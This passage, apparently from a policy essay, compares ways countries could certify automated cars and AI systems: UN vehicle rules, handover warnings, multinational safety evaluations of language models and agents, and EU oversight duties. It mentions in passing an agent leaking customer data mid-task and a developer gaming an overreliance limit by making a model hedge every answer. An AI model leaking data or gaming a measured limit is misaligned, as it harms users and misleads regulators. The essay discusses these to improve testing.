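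The agreement gives receiving countries some protection. A country that finds a vehicle doesn't meet the regulation tells the authority that approved the vehicle. If the fault breaches a technical requirement, that authority must inform all the other members, which can ban the vehicle until the manufacturer fixes it. If the manufacturer hasn't fixed it within three months, or six with an extension, the authority must withdraw the approval. The 1998 agreement has no shared approvals to withdraw, which is one reason China's suspension of new licences after the Wuhan robotaxi outage had no automatic effect abroad.

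### Braking and heeding a warning

Some properties belong to the machine, while others depend on where and by whom it is used.

| Property | What can change the result | Whom or what to test |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance on a dry track | The car's design and software | One example of each version |
| Obeying traffic rules | Local roads, signs and laws | The car on local roads or a good simulation |
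| Accuracy of a chatbot's answers | The language of the question and answer | The model in each language |
| Whether a driver heeds a warning | Training, habits and what the driver is doing | People like those who will drive the car |
| Whether a reader checks a confident answer | Language, knowledge and the cost of checking | People like those who will read it |

An authority can certify braking once and expect the result to hold in another country. But the certificate covers only the version tested, and some newer cars use a single AI model for everything from recognising objects to choosing a route through traffic. Japan has asked UN negotiators to consider special requirements for these cars because investigators may be unable to reproduce a decision or find its cause. The motoring federation FIA calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework in *First UN Global Regulations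 on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). A second phase of negotiations runs until 2029.

The UN rules also cover the user's role. Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the rules distinguish systems that need a person ready to take over from those that don't. The first kind must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state, for example by stopping.

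Negotiators are still working out what "ready" means. The current text relies partly on where the person is looking. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that the person should also be physically able to reach the controls and have responded appropriately. They want warnings to combine light with sound or vibration, and to grow stronger if the person is slow to react. They also propose that the car switch off any film it is showing when the handover begins.

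Only a test with people can show how many of them respond to a warning in time, and an engineer who helped design the warning would be a poor test subject. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that test users should have the range of skills and behaviour expected among real users, and that manufacturers should justify the number they recruit. A manufacturer following this guidance should test a car intended for Germany and Japan with people who resemble the drivers in both countries.

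Japan has proposed a lamp to show people outside a car that it is driving itself, and reports that about 70% of people surveyed in Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany support making this visible. The lamp's brightness would need testing only once, but its effect on traffic could differ between countries if American drivers are more willing than Japanese drivers to cut in front of automated cars, as Karpus and colleagues suggest.

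### Joint testing in ten languages

Language models have no equivalent of the 1958 agreement. The closest thing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments launched in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its current name in December 2025.

Singapore's institute led the network's main multilingual exercise, with participants from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes how they tested two models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards.

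Human reviewers and an automated language-model grader judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The automated grader's reliability compared with human review also varied. The participants concluded that future exercises need translations that fit the local culture, better-tested instructions for automated graders, and clearer guidelines for human reviewers.

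Disagreement between graders can make a model look safer in the language in which it is more dangerous. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in English and 15% in Telugu, and the automated grader catches 90% of the harmful English answers but only half of the Telugu ones. It never marks a safe answer as harmful. The measured rates will be 9% in English and 7.5% in Telugu, so the model will look safer in Telugu. If human reviewers check a sample and find that the grader misses half of the harmful Telugu answers, researchers can double the 7.5% to recover the true rate of 15%.

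That correction assumes the human reviewers are right. A Kenyan reviewer and a French one may disagree about whether an answer gives too much detail about a crime, just as newsrooms in the EBU study may have disagreed about what counted as a significant mistake. Having bilingual reviewers grade the same answers in two languages would help separate differences between the models' answers from differences between reviewers.

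A later exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on cybersecurity. The participants focused more on how to run such tests than on the agents' scores. Agents need to be graded differently from chatbots because an agent could leak a customer's data halfway through a task and still end with a harmless message.

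These exercises set no pass mark, and no government has to accept their results. They also examined the models' outputs but not how people would use them. A model could have equally strong safeguards in Japanese and English, but its users might still rely on its incorrect outputs more often in one language.

### A 10% limit on overreliance risk

Rathi and colleagues estimate GPT-4o's overreliance risk (reliance on confident answers times their error rate) at 7.47% in English, 8.71% in French, 9.55% in German and 11.72% in Japanese. If a regulator refused any model with a risk above 10%, GPT-4o would pass in the first three languages and fail in Japanese.

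If Japan had to recognise an approval based on the English test, it would have to admit a model that fails the limit in Japanese. Averaging the four languages' figures wouldn't prevent this, because the average is 9.36%, which passes.

The developer could bring the Japanese figure down to 10% by cutting the error rate of confident answers from 14.85% to about 12.7%, or by getting users to rely on 67% of those answers instead of 79%. Only the first is entirely under the developer's control. The second might involve wording that Japanese readers recognise as expressing doubt, which the developer would have to test with them.

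A developer could also easily get around a single limit by making a model hedge every answer, which would leave no confident answers to count. Users might then reject much of its correct advice. The regulator would therefore need a second limit on how often people reject correct answers, and would have to count answers that contain no expression of confidence.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses automation bias but sets no numerical limit on it. The article covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying"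 on its output.

Article 14 doesn't cover every system discussed so far. A chatbot answering geography questions isn't high-risk under the Act, and the EU regulates automated cars mainly through its vehicle laws. For systems that are covered, the developer must provide the means of oversight, and the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

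These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They were postponed partly because the supporting standards were late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline, then adopted faster procedures, aiming to finish by the end of 2026. Their draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers record-keeping and transparency.

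Once the European Commission cites one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. For most high-risk uses, developers assess their own compliance. If a standard requires only a warning about automation bias, a company could meet it without checking whether anyone heeds the warning.

### How to test compliance in different populations

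A good test of automation bias would give people realistic work that includes some planted mistakes. A quiz would be easy to run, but it would test only awareness, and people who know about the bias can still accept bad advice when they are busy. Suppose a recruitment tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Suppose also that recruiters in three countries perform equally well without a warning but respond differently when they receive one.

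| | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All three countries, no warning | 40 | 90 |
| Country A, with warning | 20 | 108 |
| Country B, with warning | 36 | 99 |
| Country C, with warning | 20 | 270 |

The warning works fairly well in country A and has little effect in B. In C, it prevents as many accepted mistakes as in A, but it also makes recruiters suspicious of all recommendations, so they reject 180 more good ones. Recruiters in all three countries might pass the quiz, and a test that only counted accepted mistakes would score A and C the same.

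The number of participants depends on how close the product is to the limit. For a limit *L* and a true rate *p*, a test that gives an unsafe product at most a 5% chance of passing, and a safe one an 80% chance, needs about

*n* = [(1.645√(*L*(1 − *L*)) + 0.84√(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*L* − *p*)]²

independent decisions. With a limit of 10% and a true rate of 7.47%, *n* is about 800. Decisions by the same person aren't independent, however. If each person makes 30 decisions and any two of them have a correlation of 0.1, the test needs 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9 times as many decisions, or about 3,100. That takes 104 people.

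At GPT-4o's German rate of 9.55%, the same test would need about 3,500 people. A regulator would have to either reject products that only just meet the limit or accept weaker evidence for them. Testing a few dozen people in each country would rarely show whether a product meets the limit.

Participants should also vary in age, experience and knowledge of the subject. Attitudes to AI vary much more within countries than between them. If behaviour does too, a test that includes beginners and older users in one country may reveal more than a test of young graduates in five countries.

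### One standard, mutual recognition or a common core

With a single international standard, every country would use the same test and pass mark. This would make results easy to compare and prevent governments from inventing awkward local requirements. This approach works well for braking. For overreliance, countries would have to agree on whose users to test and how much risk to accept, and the people exposed to it may reasonably disagree. The UN negotiators avoided part of this difficulty by leaving out numerical limits, so two authorities could apply the same wording with different strictness.

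Mutual recognition spares manufacturers from repeating tests, but it also lets them seek approval from the most lenient authority. Suppose each of 20 authorities has a 5% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe system. If their mistakes are independent and a manufacturer applies to all of them, its chance of getting at least one approval is 64%. Under the 1958 agreement, authorities can ask one another for lists of refused and withdrawn approvals, which reduces the problem only if they ask before approving the system.

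Under the third option, a common core with local user testing, countries would recognise one another's tests of the machine and add a test with their own users where the result could differ. Suppose the core tests cost $5 million, each user test costs $200,000 and 40 countries want to approve the product. Repeating everything in each country would cost $208 million, while testing the core once and users in all 40 would cost $13 million. If countries whose drivers share a language and similar training also shared user test results, ten user tests might be enough, for a total of $7 million. Full mutual recognition would cost $5.2 million, so most of the savings come from sharing the core.

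The main objection to local tests is that they can become trade barriers. A government could protect its own carmakers by demanding a slow or expensive test, or by choosing test users and pass marks that favour domestic designs. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers had worried national rules would shut cars developed for one market out of others. The 1958 agreement bans further testing of approved types to prevent this kind of barrier, and its preamble lists reducing technical barriers to trade among its aims.

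Rules can limit this danger. World trade law already allows safety requirements that treat foreign and domestic products alike and restrict trade no more than necessary. Countries could agree on one test method, publish the pass marks in advance, set a deadline for results and accept tests run by any qualified laboratory with suitable participants. A government would also have to give evidence that its users might react differently, such as a difference in language or driver training. Citing national culture in general wouldn't be enough, because cultural theory predicted behaviour poorly in the drone experiment.

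With these limits, the common core is the best choice for systems that rely on people's judgement, such as cars that hand back control and software that advises recruiters. It also gives national regulators a visible role, which may make the process more legitimate where people have little confidence in international bodies. A robotaxi that never hands control to passengers needs local user tests much less, though it must still handle local roads. If several products in a row produce the same results in two countries, those countries should drop the second test.
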